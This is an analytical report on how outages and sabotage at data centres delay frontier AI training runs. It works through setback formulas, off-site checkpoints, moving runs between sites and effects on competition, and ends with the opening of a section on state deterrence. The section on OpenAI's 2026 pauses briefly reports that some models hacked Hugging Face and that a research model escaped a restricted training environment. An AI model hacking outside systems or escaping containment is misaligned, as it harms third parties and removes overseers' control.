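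War slows repairs in ways that a single act of sabotage would not. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports that Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight companies in Ukraine since 23 September, hitting some of them more than once. Crews cannot work normally at a building that may be struck again, and suppliers may not want to deliver there. Sanctions had also made it hard for Yandex to modernise its supercomputers well before the strikes. A developer in a country at peace would avoid most of these problems, so its repairs should be faster than those in the Gulf, but we cannot calculate from these cases how much faster.

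The owner may also decide not to rebuild. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* suggests that the threat of further attacks might make restoring Sasovo pointless, even if it were technically possible. Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, responded to strikes on its large warehouses by spreading its stock over smaller ones. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other investment in 2026, so it could afford to rebuild in the Gulf, but it may find better uses for the equipment elsewhere. A long outage can therefore result from a business decision as much as from slow repairs. A developer with a half-finished run has more reason to rebuild quickly, though much of that urgency disappears once the run has moved to another site.

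Published cases also over-represent severe damage. Drone strikes on data centres make the news even when little happens. ServerNews, for example, links to a report of an attack on a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, after which all systems worked normally. But a pump failure that stops a training run for half a day would probably go unreported. Most incidents may therefore be shorter and cheaper than those in the table, and an average over the table would overstate the usual setback.

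Even the cause of a reported incident can be unclear. After the Sasovo strike, The Insider compared how Russian news agencies had quoted the same company statement. RBC's version said a fire broke out after a drone attack, while Interfax's almost identical version said "an incident occurred". Someone compiling statistics from the Interfax report couldn't tell an attack from an electrical fault. Such gaps would distort any estimate of how often sabotage happens.

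### Whether an attack has stopped a frontier run

No publicly known attack has halted a frontier training run. The Yandex strikes come closest, since they took offline computers that the company uses to train language models. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes Yandex on 26 October still referring to when they would be "brought back online". It is unclear whether a training run was in progress at Sasovo on 8 October, but if so, it had lost at least 18 days by then, unless Yandex had continued it on other machines.

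Yandex's machines are also far from the frontier. The Insider reports that the three have a combined capacity of 50.36 petaflops, which implies a few thousand A100s. That is a few percent of the number of accelerators in the reference run, and the A100 is older and slower than the chips in current frontier runs. According to a source close to the company, the three machines work independently and can be housed in different places. This makes them much easier to move than a cluster of 100,000 accelerators on one network.

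The lack of a known case of sabotage is better evidence against long stoppages than against short ones. A developer whose main site was out of action for months could hardly hide it from customers, investors and thousands of employees. Outsiders would not see a half-day stoppage, and the developer would have little reason to announce it, even if it suspected sabotage.

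## Estimating the delay when the run can move to another site

Yandex restored its main services within three weeks by moving them elsewhere instead of waiting for repairs. A developer that loses a training site can sometimes move its training run in the same way. It resumes the run at another site from a checkpoint stored off-site, using accelerators taken from experiments or customer service there. The finishing date then depends on how long the move takes and how fast the new site is, even if the original site stays out of action for months.

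### Waiting or moving

The estimate needs three numbers:

- *W* is the work left, in days at the original speed.
- *r* is the speed of the second site as a fraction of the original speed.
- *m* is the number of days from the incident until training advances at the second site.

Without the incident, the run would have finished in *W* days. After a move it finishes in *m* + *W*/*r* days, so

**setback = W/r − W + m**

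The reference run has 30 days of work left. Suppose the second site is half as fast and the move takes a week. The remaining work then takes 60 days instead of 30, and the setback is 60 − 30 + 7 = 37 days. If the original site is out for 180 days, waiting for it delays the run nearly five times as long as moving.

The reference case now has an estimate for each grade of incident:

| Incident | Response | Setback | Accelerator-hours lost |
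|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour power loss, no damage | wait | 13 hours | 1.3 million |
| Ten-day outage, 10% attrition | wait | 12.9 days | 31 million |
| Site out for 180 days | wait | 180 days | about 432 million |
| Site out for 180 days | move | 37 days | about 432 million |

In the ten-day case, the outage and slower training on 92,000 accelerators cause 12.6 days of delay, and rollback and restart add seven hours, for a total of 12.9 days. If replacement chips arrive during the outage, the total delay falls to 10.3 days.

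The last two rows have the same loss of compute because 100,000 accelerators stand idle for 180 days in both cases. Moving the run changes only which work the developer gives up.

With these numbers, moving for good sets the run back less than waiting if the outage lasts longer than 37 days. The developer may not know in the first week how long the outage will last, but it can start the move anyway and bring the run back if the repair turns out to be quick. Suppose the original site returns after *D* days and moving back takes *b* days. By day *D* the run has made *r* × (*D* − *m*) days of progress elsewhere, so the setback is *D* + *b* − *r* × (*D* − *m*). If *b* is one day, moving out and back beats waiting for any outage longer than about nine days. For a ten-day outage the gain would be less than a day, which hardly justifies clearing 50,000 accelerators. For the two-month repair assumed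 earlier, the setback is 60 days if the developer waits, 37 if it moves the run for good, and 34.5 if it moves the run out and back.

### What an off-site checkpoint is worth

The formula assumes that the second site can resume almost exactly where the first one stopped. If the run has to repeat *L* days of work, the setback becomes

**(W + L)/r − W + m**

If the incident on day 60 destroys every copy, *L* is 60 and the setback is 90/0.5 − 30 + 7 = 157 days. In the reference case, an off-site checkpoint therefore saves 120 days.

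| | Recent off-site checkpoint | Every copy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Move within a week to a site half as fast | 37 days | 157 days |
| Wait 180 days for the original site | 180 days | 240 days |

Copying such a checkpoint off-site takes few resources by comparison. Epoch AI counts 12 bytes of saved state per parameter. By that count, the 102-billion-parameter model in Lablup's run would need 1.2 terabytes, close to the 1.3 or so that each save took up. A model of two trillion parameters would need 24 terabytes. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) puts the time to transfer a petabyte at 22.2 hours at 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) and 0.7 hours at 3,200 Gbps. At the lower speed, 24 terabytes would take about half an hour. Sending all of the reference run's checkpoints off-site, one every two hours, would use an average of 27 Gbps.

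The second site also needs the training data. Thirty trillion tokens (pieces of text), at four bytes each, come to 120 terabytes, which can be transferred in less than three hours at 100 Gbps. Images and video take up far more space, so a developer that uses them would benefit from keeping a copy at the second site from the start.

The transfer takes hours, so most of the assumed week is for deciding to move, clearing the machines, adapting the run to fewer accelerators, restarting it cold, and checking that the model still learns as it did before. No developer seems to have published how long this takes for a frontier run. A rehearsal would give a much better estimate than the assumed week.

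The off-site checkpoint doesn't have to be very recent. If the developer sends one a day, it is half a day old on average, and repeating half a day of work at half speed takes one day. If the developer sends one a week, repeating the lost work takes seven days on average, as long as the move itself. Keeping some older copies off-site also helps, in case a hidden fault has corrupted the latest ones.

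A developer that loses every checkpoint may still keep most of what it learned while preparing for the run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. They argue that a competitor who learned what worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The same should apply to a developer repeating its own run, if its code, data and experiment records survive elsewhere.

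### How much capacity developers have elsewhere

The assumption of half speed is plausible only if the developer has enough suitable accelerators outside the lost site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute five developers used at the end of 2025. The reference run would need about 255,000 H100-equivalents on NVIDIA chips like those at Abilene.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Reference run as a share |
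|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 21% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 26% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 41% |

Continuing the run at half speed at a second site would take half these shares. All five developers have grown since then, so the shares should now be smaller for a run of the same size.

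Developers also differ in how widely they spread their compute. Epoch AI's data on individual sites suggest that Anthropic's largest site held about 40% of its compute at the end of 2025, while Google DeepMind's held at most 13%. These figures are rough because they combine two uncertain estimates and a site can have several users. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Capacity that isn't running yet can't help after an incident, though, and the same analyst warns that contracted capacity may not yet have power or permits.

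Final training runs use a small share of a developer's compute over a year. Denain and Wu put them at 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If a tenth of that went to final runs, those runs used about 5% of OpenAI's compute. But a run uses more than the yearly average while it is under way. If the developer did all of its final training in one 90-day run, that run would occupy about 20% of the machines until it finished.

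Organizations other than the leading developers also have computing capacity. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It also found, in another analysis, that available compute has grown relative to the size of training runs. Few of those machines will be idle, though, and a cloud company would have to move other customers to free 50,000 of them on one network.

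If a developer loses a whole site like Abilene, it may have to move not only the training run but also the experiments and customer traffic from the three quarters of the machines that the run wasn't using. It should therefore estimate *r* from the computing capacity left after serving any work it would not give up for the run.

### Runs that already span several sites

If a run already uses several sites, it can continue at the surviving ones without a move. In the best-documented case, Google trained *Gemini 2.5* on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centres, all working in step. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 93% of the run's training time was useful, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. But the Gemini 2.5 data centres were nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*,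 so a regional grid disturbance could have affected all of them.

Microsoft has connected its large Fairwater AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated long-distance network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the linked sites as an elastic system that can allocate different AI workloads among them. TechInformed reports that OpenAI, Microsoft's superintelligence team and Copilot products all use the system, and that the sites can train one model together. The announcements do not name a frontier model trained this way.

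A frontier run can still take place at a single site. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene.

Epoch AI argues that distance is a smaller obstacle than most people in the field think. In its example, 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network train a model together, exchanging proposed changes to the model about every five seconds. A signal can cross the network in 24 milliseconds, so bandwidth is the main requirement. With six million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second and training would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because these are simpler to run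 and more reliable.

A developer needs to have the fibre for such a network in place before an incident, because an ordinary business connection is too slow for a frontier model. Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gbps connection could exchange updates in under a second only for a model of up to 560 million parameters, and frontier models are far larger.

Google DeepMind has tested a method that needs much less bandwidth. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group of machines trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The method divides the parameters into 24 parts, and at each step a group sends one part to a central program. The program combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. If one group goes offline, the others keep training,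 as with Meta's replicas.

The researchers simulated failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips if each chip failed once a year. With eight groups, 88% of the capacity did useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that can shrink after a failure. (Google DeepMind's announcement, Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives the conventional figure as 27%, which matches a run that can't shrink.) A 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on text benchmarks with either method.

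Training also continued after whole groups dropped out, which resembles losing a site. But the experiments used thousands of real chips at most. The largest model, trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, had 12 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has two trillion. It is too early to assume that a frontier run would survive the loss of a site this way.

If a run uses *n* equal sites and permanently loses one, it continues at (*n* − 1)/*n* of its speed, and the setback is *W*/(*n* − 1). With 30 days left, the setback is 30 days for two sites, ten for four and about four for eight. A run split over two sites would be only a week better off than the reference run, because it avoids the move but still finishes at half speed. Borrowing machines at the surviving site would help in both cases.

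### What can slow or prevent a move

**Different chips.** Any accelerator could in principle use the numbers in a checkpoint, but the software around the checkpoint depends on the chip. Code for Amazon's Trainium chips does not run on NVIDIA GPUs. Even after engineers port it, it may round numbers differently, or run slowly until they tune it. A developer with several suppliers is well protected against trouble at one of them, but may have fewer sites that can continue a particular run. If adapting the software meant the move took a month instead of a week, the setback in the reference case would be 60 days instead of 37.

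Mixing generations of the same chip family is easier. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of TPU at once. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and they then added further speed differences on purpose. The model did about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the rest.

Fifty thousand free accelerators are little use to a conventional run if they sit in small clusters with slow links between them. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a network protocol that the company uses on all its largest supercomputers with NVIDIA's GB200 chips, including those at Abilene and Fairwater. One such network can connect about 131,000 GPUs. If both sites used the same chips and protocol, engineers would have less to adapt, and a move might take under a week.

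OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so they may need a supplier's agreement before changing which workloads run at which site. Google DeepMind's parent company, Google, has a vast stock of chips but rents out many of them or uses them for other purposes, so it would have to decide whose work to interrupt.

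Renting replacement capacity on this scale is expensive. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus lists an agreement for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters until May 2029. A developer in an emergency would want capacity for a few months and would have little bargaining power. It might also have to keep paying for the damaged site.

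Every extra copy of a finished or half-finished model gives thieves another place to steal it from, so a highly secure project might forbid any copy outside its own building. In the reference case, losing the site under that rule delays the run by 157 days instead of 37. If no other site meets the project's security standard, the run can't move and has to wait, and the delay is 180 days if a checkpoint survives and 240 days if none does.

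Storing a checkpoint requires much less than training from it. The project could encrypt a copy, keep the key somewhere else and put the drives in a vault with no network connection. If someone carried drives there once a day, the average loss would be half a day of work. That would remove most of the risk of having to start again, although the project would still need an approved site to train at.

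### What the move displaces

The relocated run occupies 50,000 accelerators for 60 days, taking 72 million accelerator-hours from other work. That is about 180 million H100-equivalent hours, worth $270 million to $540 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a comparable chip. Clearing the machines before the run arrives can use up to another 8.4 million accelerator-hours, if they stand idle for the whole week.

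Taking machines for the run reduces that month's sales only if those machines were serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers. A developer with that balance could take all the machines from research. OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025, so research had a smaller share, but the 50,000 accelerators would still have been only about 15% of its R&D compute at the end of that year.

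The move also takes up the time of the few engineers who know how to run training at this scale. If 100 people spend three weeks on it, the developer loses about six person-years of work, which may delay the start of the next model.

While the run is stopped, researchers can still analyse earlier results, write code and run experiments at other sites. The developer can use some of what it learns in the delayed model, for instance by choosing better data for the last 30 days or improving the reinforcement learning that follows. Changes to the model's basic design have to wait for the next run.

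New methods reduce the setback more if the run has to start again from scratch. Suppose the developer has found a way to reach the same capability with a fifth less compute. The new run then needs 72 days of work instead of 90, and the setback falls from 157 days to 121. A developer might even skip the lost model and start on its successor.

But the experiments that produce such improvements are also the easiest work to displace. A developer that moves the run gets the current model sooner but sets back later ones. If the outage will last only a few weeks, the developer may reasonably prefer to wait and let the experiments continue.

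### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. It assumes a permanent move.

| Change to the reference case | Setback with an off-site checkpoint | Setback if every copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 days | 157 days |
| Second site at a quarter of the speed | 97 days | 337 days |
| Second site at three quarters of the speed | 17 days | 97 days |
| Second site at full speed | 7 days | 67 days |
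| Incident on day 30 | 67 days | 127 days |
| Incident on day 80 | 17 days | 177 days |
| Move takes 30 days | 60 days | 180 days |

Whether an off-site checkpoint exists makes the largest difference to the delay, 120 days in the reference case, and is also the easiest input to settle in advance. If there is a checkpoint, the speed of the second site matters most, and overestimating it causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. If the site runs at 40% of the original speed instead of 50%, the setback grows by 15 days, but at 60% it shrinks by only 10. Even a slow site can be worth using, since anything above about 15% of the original speed beats a wait of 180 days.

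A later incident causes a shorter delay if the run has an off-site checkpoint, because less work is left to do at the slower speed, but a longer delay if it has none, because the run has more work to repeat. Off-site checkpoints therefore save more time as the run goes on, from almost nothing on the first day to 160 days on day 80.

Losing more than one site need not lengthen the delay much, as long as one suitable site and one checkpoint remain. Suppose the relocated run loses its second site after 30 days there, with 15 days of work left at the original site's speed. If the third site is also half as fast as the original and the next move takes another week, the total setback is 44 days instead of 37. If the third site is a quarter as fast, the setback is 74 days. The displaced work grows faster than the delay, because fewer sites have to handle all of the developer's research and customers.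 The delay grows sharply only when the last suitable site or the last checkpoint is lost. If the only off-site checkpoint was at the second site and both sites fail together, the run has to start again, so a developer concerned about this risk should keep copies in at least two other places.

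## Judging whether the delay changes competition between developers

In the reference case, moving the run to another site delays the model by 37 days. The developer loses its lead only if a rival can release an equally good model before the delayed one arrives. Leads are usually reported as differences in test scores, so comparing the delay with a lead requires converting days into points.

### Converting days into capability

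The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Globaia notes beside its chart of the index that the scale is otherwise arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. At the newer rate:

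**points lost = setback in days × 14 / 365**

| Reference case | Setback | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour power loss, no damage | 13 hours | 0.02 |
| Ten-day outage, 10% attrition | 12.9 days | 0.5 |
| Move to a site half as fast | 37 days | 1.4 |
| The same move with every checkpoint lost | 157 days | 6.0 |
| Wait 180 days for the original site | 180 days | 6.9 |

The first three amounts are smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that held the record in June 2026, extends about three points either side of 162.5. Scores also change after publication. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave OpenAI's model 166 points, but by November *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put it at 169. That three-point change equals 78 days of average progress, twice the delay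 from moving the run.

The formula also spreads progress evenly over the year, while a developer's best score actually jumps with each release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, about five points above the company's previous best. If only that model had been 37 days late, Anthropic's best score would have been about five points lower for those 37 days and unchanged afterwards. The 1.4-point figure is the average loss for a developer whose later models are all 37 days late too.

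### How far ahead the leaders are

Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by five points. At 14 points a year that is a lead of 130 days, but it lasted about a week. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level, and the two shared the top of the index when Hong (2026) compared them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Release dates are a better measure for close rivals, because the trend gives the average pace of the whole field and can't predict when a particular rival will release its next model. Even the 12.9-day setback from a ten-day outage would have moved Fable 5.2's release to after GPT-6.2 Astra's.

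Short leads are normal. In Epoch AI's list of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, records stood for an average of 53 days, and 44 days from August 2025 onwards. The record passed from one company to another five times. Google held it twice, for 16 days in spring 2025 and for 23 days that autumn. If either Google model had been 37 days late, it would never have held the record.

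Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until the next release, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

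Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months, so the conversion between points and months is again only approximate.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the previous version four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

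All these lags are between public models. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka cautions, so a closed developer's true lead could be longer.

Which developer leads also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra took the overall ECI record with a very strong score in mathematics, but Lee found that it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, October 2026) quoted another Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi scored 55, ahead of both those models at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A claim that a setback ended a developer's lead is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

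### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its own training twice in 2026, which gives a partial comparison with a delay caused by sabotage. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). Some of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its researchers had judged the unreleased Astra a critical cybersecurity risk.

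A second pause began after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The pause covered OpenAI's most capable models and ended on 1 October.

An eleven-day delay amounts to about 0.4 ECI points, and it did no obvious damage to OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which took the ECI record, within 24 days of the August announcement. Less than seven weeks after the second pause ended, GPT-6.2 Astra was level with the best model in the world.

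This is weak evidence about sabotage. Astra already existed when OpenAI announced the first pause, so its release reflected earlier training. Developers release models weeks or months after training them, so the effect of losing two weeks may appear much later. Unlike a sabotaged developer, OpenAI also chose to stop, and its accelerators still worked and could do other jobs.

Customers kept their access to ChatGPT during the second pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The article also reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Because a main rival also slowed down, OpenAI probably fell behind less than the length of its pauses suggests.

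In some respects the pauses set development back more than a power failure of the same length would. OpenAI abandoned the run involved in the September incident and planned a new one. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the hardware used by the work it monitors. OpenAI also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to its head of safety systems (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

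The second pause may have kept OpenAI from setting a record. Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. If the model had come out 11 days earlier, it would have been available by 6 November, at least three days before Fable 5.2. Nobody outside the company knows whether the pause delayed the model's release.

### Rivals, customers and investors

A developer can charge a high price for a new model only until customers can get something similar for less. On the index that Raschka uses, an open-weight model from Moonshot matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If Fable 5.1 had been 37 days late and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the gap would have been 27 days. Willison gives the price of Moonshot's Kimi as half that of Claude Opus 5.5. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a fear that capable open models will wreck the margins of frontier developers, and a developer whose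 model was late would face that pressure sooner after release.

Moonshot might not have kept to its schedule, though. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot denies Kimi K3 owed its progress to distillation. If followers do learn from the leader's public models, a delay to the leader's release also delays the followers.

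Many customers don't need the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judge in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of Fable 5.2. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Buyers with such tasks are unlikely to change supplier over a difference of 1.4 points.

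Customers are more likely to notice a shortage of computing capacity than a delayed model. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much compute. All of OpenAI's sites were presumably working at the time. If a developer already this short of capacity loses a site, it may have to turn customers away within days, long before anyone notices that its next model is late.

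A delay can hurt a developer's reputation quickly, but the harm need not last. 佘 writes that more than two months without a major Chinese release led people to ask whether the country's developers had fallen behind for good, until Kimi K3.1 Pro changed the mood. This is one columnist's impression of a whole industry. Still, a developer that needed to raise money during such a gap could suffer from the delay even if its next model restored confidence. Malik reports that in August investors and lenders were already nervous about spending on data centres.

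### AI that speeds up AI research

Another argument for taking short delays seriously is that the late model would have helped to build the next one. Suppose it lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the model they already use. During a setback of *S* days, they do *S* days of work at the old speed, which would have taken only *S*/*s* days with the new model. If the research for the next model takes longer than the setback, that model is late by

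**knock-on delay = S × (1 − 1/s)**

If sabotage delays a model by 37 days, the next model is about 6 days late when the delayed model speeds up research by 20%, 18.5 days late when it doubles the speed, and 33 days late when it makes research ten times as fast. AI-driven research therefore carries some of the delay over to the next model, but even an enormous speed-up can't make that model more than 37 days late.

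However, the same gap in days can become a larger gap in capability. If faster research doubled the pace of progress to 28 points a year, 37 days of progress would amount to 2.8 points instead of 1.4. The gap in days would also grow only if the leader used its advantage against the rival, for instance by winning its customers and spending the revenue on chips that the rival needs.

There is little evidence that AI contributions to research have begun to accelerate progress. Progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI links that to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning rather than to AI doing research. Fable 5.2 is stronger evidence. It scored six points above the trend for its release date, which puts it about five months early and at the very edge of the range that Epoch AI expected for the next record. Bogaart and colleagues agree that AI contributions to research could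 accelerate progress, but caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. GPT-6.2 Astra soon added a second, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't establish the cause.

The record keeps passing from one developer to another, and in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon came closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This is evidence against the argument that early leads compound, because if they did, the leading developer should by now be pulling away from the others. The argument could still become right, since it depends on *s*, which may be rising. Researchers can also use models that their company has not released, so a developer should compare the delayed model with the best one it has internally.

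### Other models in preparation and new sites

Developers rarely depend on one model for long. OpenAI set four records in a row between December 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of 28 to 56 days. If each model needed its own 90-day run, the runs must have overlapped, and losing one would not have delayed the others. But some of the models may have shared a pre-training run and differed only in the reinforcement learning that followed. In that case, losing the shared run would have delayed several models. Only someone with access to the developer's plans can check which is true.

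New sites also make up for lost capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. If a developer's total capacity grew at the same pace, new sites would replace a lost share *x* of it after 9 × log₂(1 + *x*) months. A developer with 13% of its compute at the lost site, the upper estimate for Google DeepMind's largest site, would need about seven weeks. One with 40% there, roughly Anthropic's position at the end of 2025, would need more than four months, and one with a single site would need nine months.

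These times assume that construction stays on schedule. Malik reports that a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas will start receiving power in 2028 instead of 2027, because its developer needed more engineering time to reach the reliability that Microsoft requires. The AI developer whose site was sabotaged will also have had other plans for its new capacity. Using that capacity to replace the old site delays those plans, which sets back later models even when the current one recovers.

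### What the idle accelerators cost

Public rental quotes for 100,000 current accelerators are hard to find, so the estimate again uses Denain and Wu's $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those rates, leaving the reference run's 255,000 H100-equivalents idle costs $9 million to $18 million a day.

The six-hour power loss sets the run back 13 hours and costs $5 million to $10 million in lost compute. The ten-day outage costs about $120 million to $240 million. A 180-day outage costs $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion, whether the run waits or moves to another site. The upper figure is more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

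The rental estimate for the reference case is between $6,400 and $12,800 a minute. Malik's estimates of lost revenue range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, depending on the facility and its work. The rental estimate is near the bottom of that range and covers the price of the compute, but not what the developer would have earned with it. Jason Hoffman, chief strategy officer of the data-centre operator Switch, told Malik that this lost revenue, rather than the broken pump or breaker, is the main cost of a breakdown.

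### The length at which the answer changes

A delay of a few days has no effect on competition that outsiders could measure. A delay of one to six weeks can decide which of two closely matched developers releases first, and it shortens how long the new model can earn a premium, but the delayed developer will probably recover its position with a later release. If the delay exceeds about six weeks, the developer will likely miss the whole period in which its model would have held the record, since recent records have stood for 44 days on average.

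A delay has a larger effect on competition once it reaches about three months. By then, the best open-weight models have typically caught up with the model the developer was about to release, so customers could run a comparable one on their own machines. The delay then changes the developer's position in the whole market as well as its rank among two or three leaders. The three-month boundary is a judgement, and on Raschka's figures the open-weight lag at release has varied from about two months to six.

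These lengths refer to the release date, which may slip by less than the training run does. A developer can make up some days by shortening pre-release tests, although those include safety tests. It may also find that something other than training held the release back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

If a developer permanently loses a site, the speed of its second site determines whether the delay is above or below these thresholds. The next table uses the same assumptions as before, 30 days of remaining work and a week for the move.

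| To keep the setback under | Speed needed with an off-site checkpoint | Speed needed if every copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 81% of the original | more than twice the original |
| 44 days | 45% | 134% |
| 90 days | 27% | 80% |

If the developer has an off-site checkpoint, a second site a little more than a quarter as fast as the first is enough to keep the delay under three months. Without an off-site checkpoint, the developer needs a second site almost as large as the first.

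A run that already spans four or more equal sites is delayed less still, by under two weeks even if it loses one site permanently. Losing a site also disrupts the developer's other work less, because each site holds a smaller share of the developer's compute.

A developer with only one site has to wait for repairs, so whether it keeps its lead depends on how long they take. If its model would have been 93 days ahead of the best open-weight one, the assumed two-month repair would leave it about a month ahead. A 180-day repair would leave it almost three months behind.

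## Judging whether the delay changes the position of a state project

Unlike a company, a government that runs or directs an AI project has few customers to lose from a delay, but it may fear one because it believes that the first country to build a far more capable AI will dominate the rest. Rivals that share this belief have a motive for sabotage, but must weigh the time they would gain against the risk of war.

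In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this motive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they predicted that states would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still strike back.

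### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the fear that the only country with superintelligence could develop weapons faster than anyone else, and might become able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that no promise of peaceful use would reassure other countries. They think a country could get that far ahead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next.

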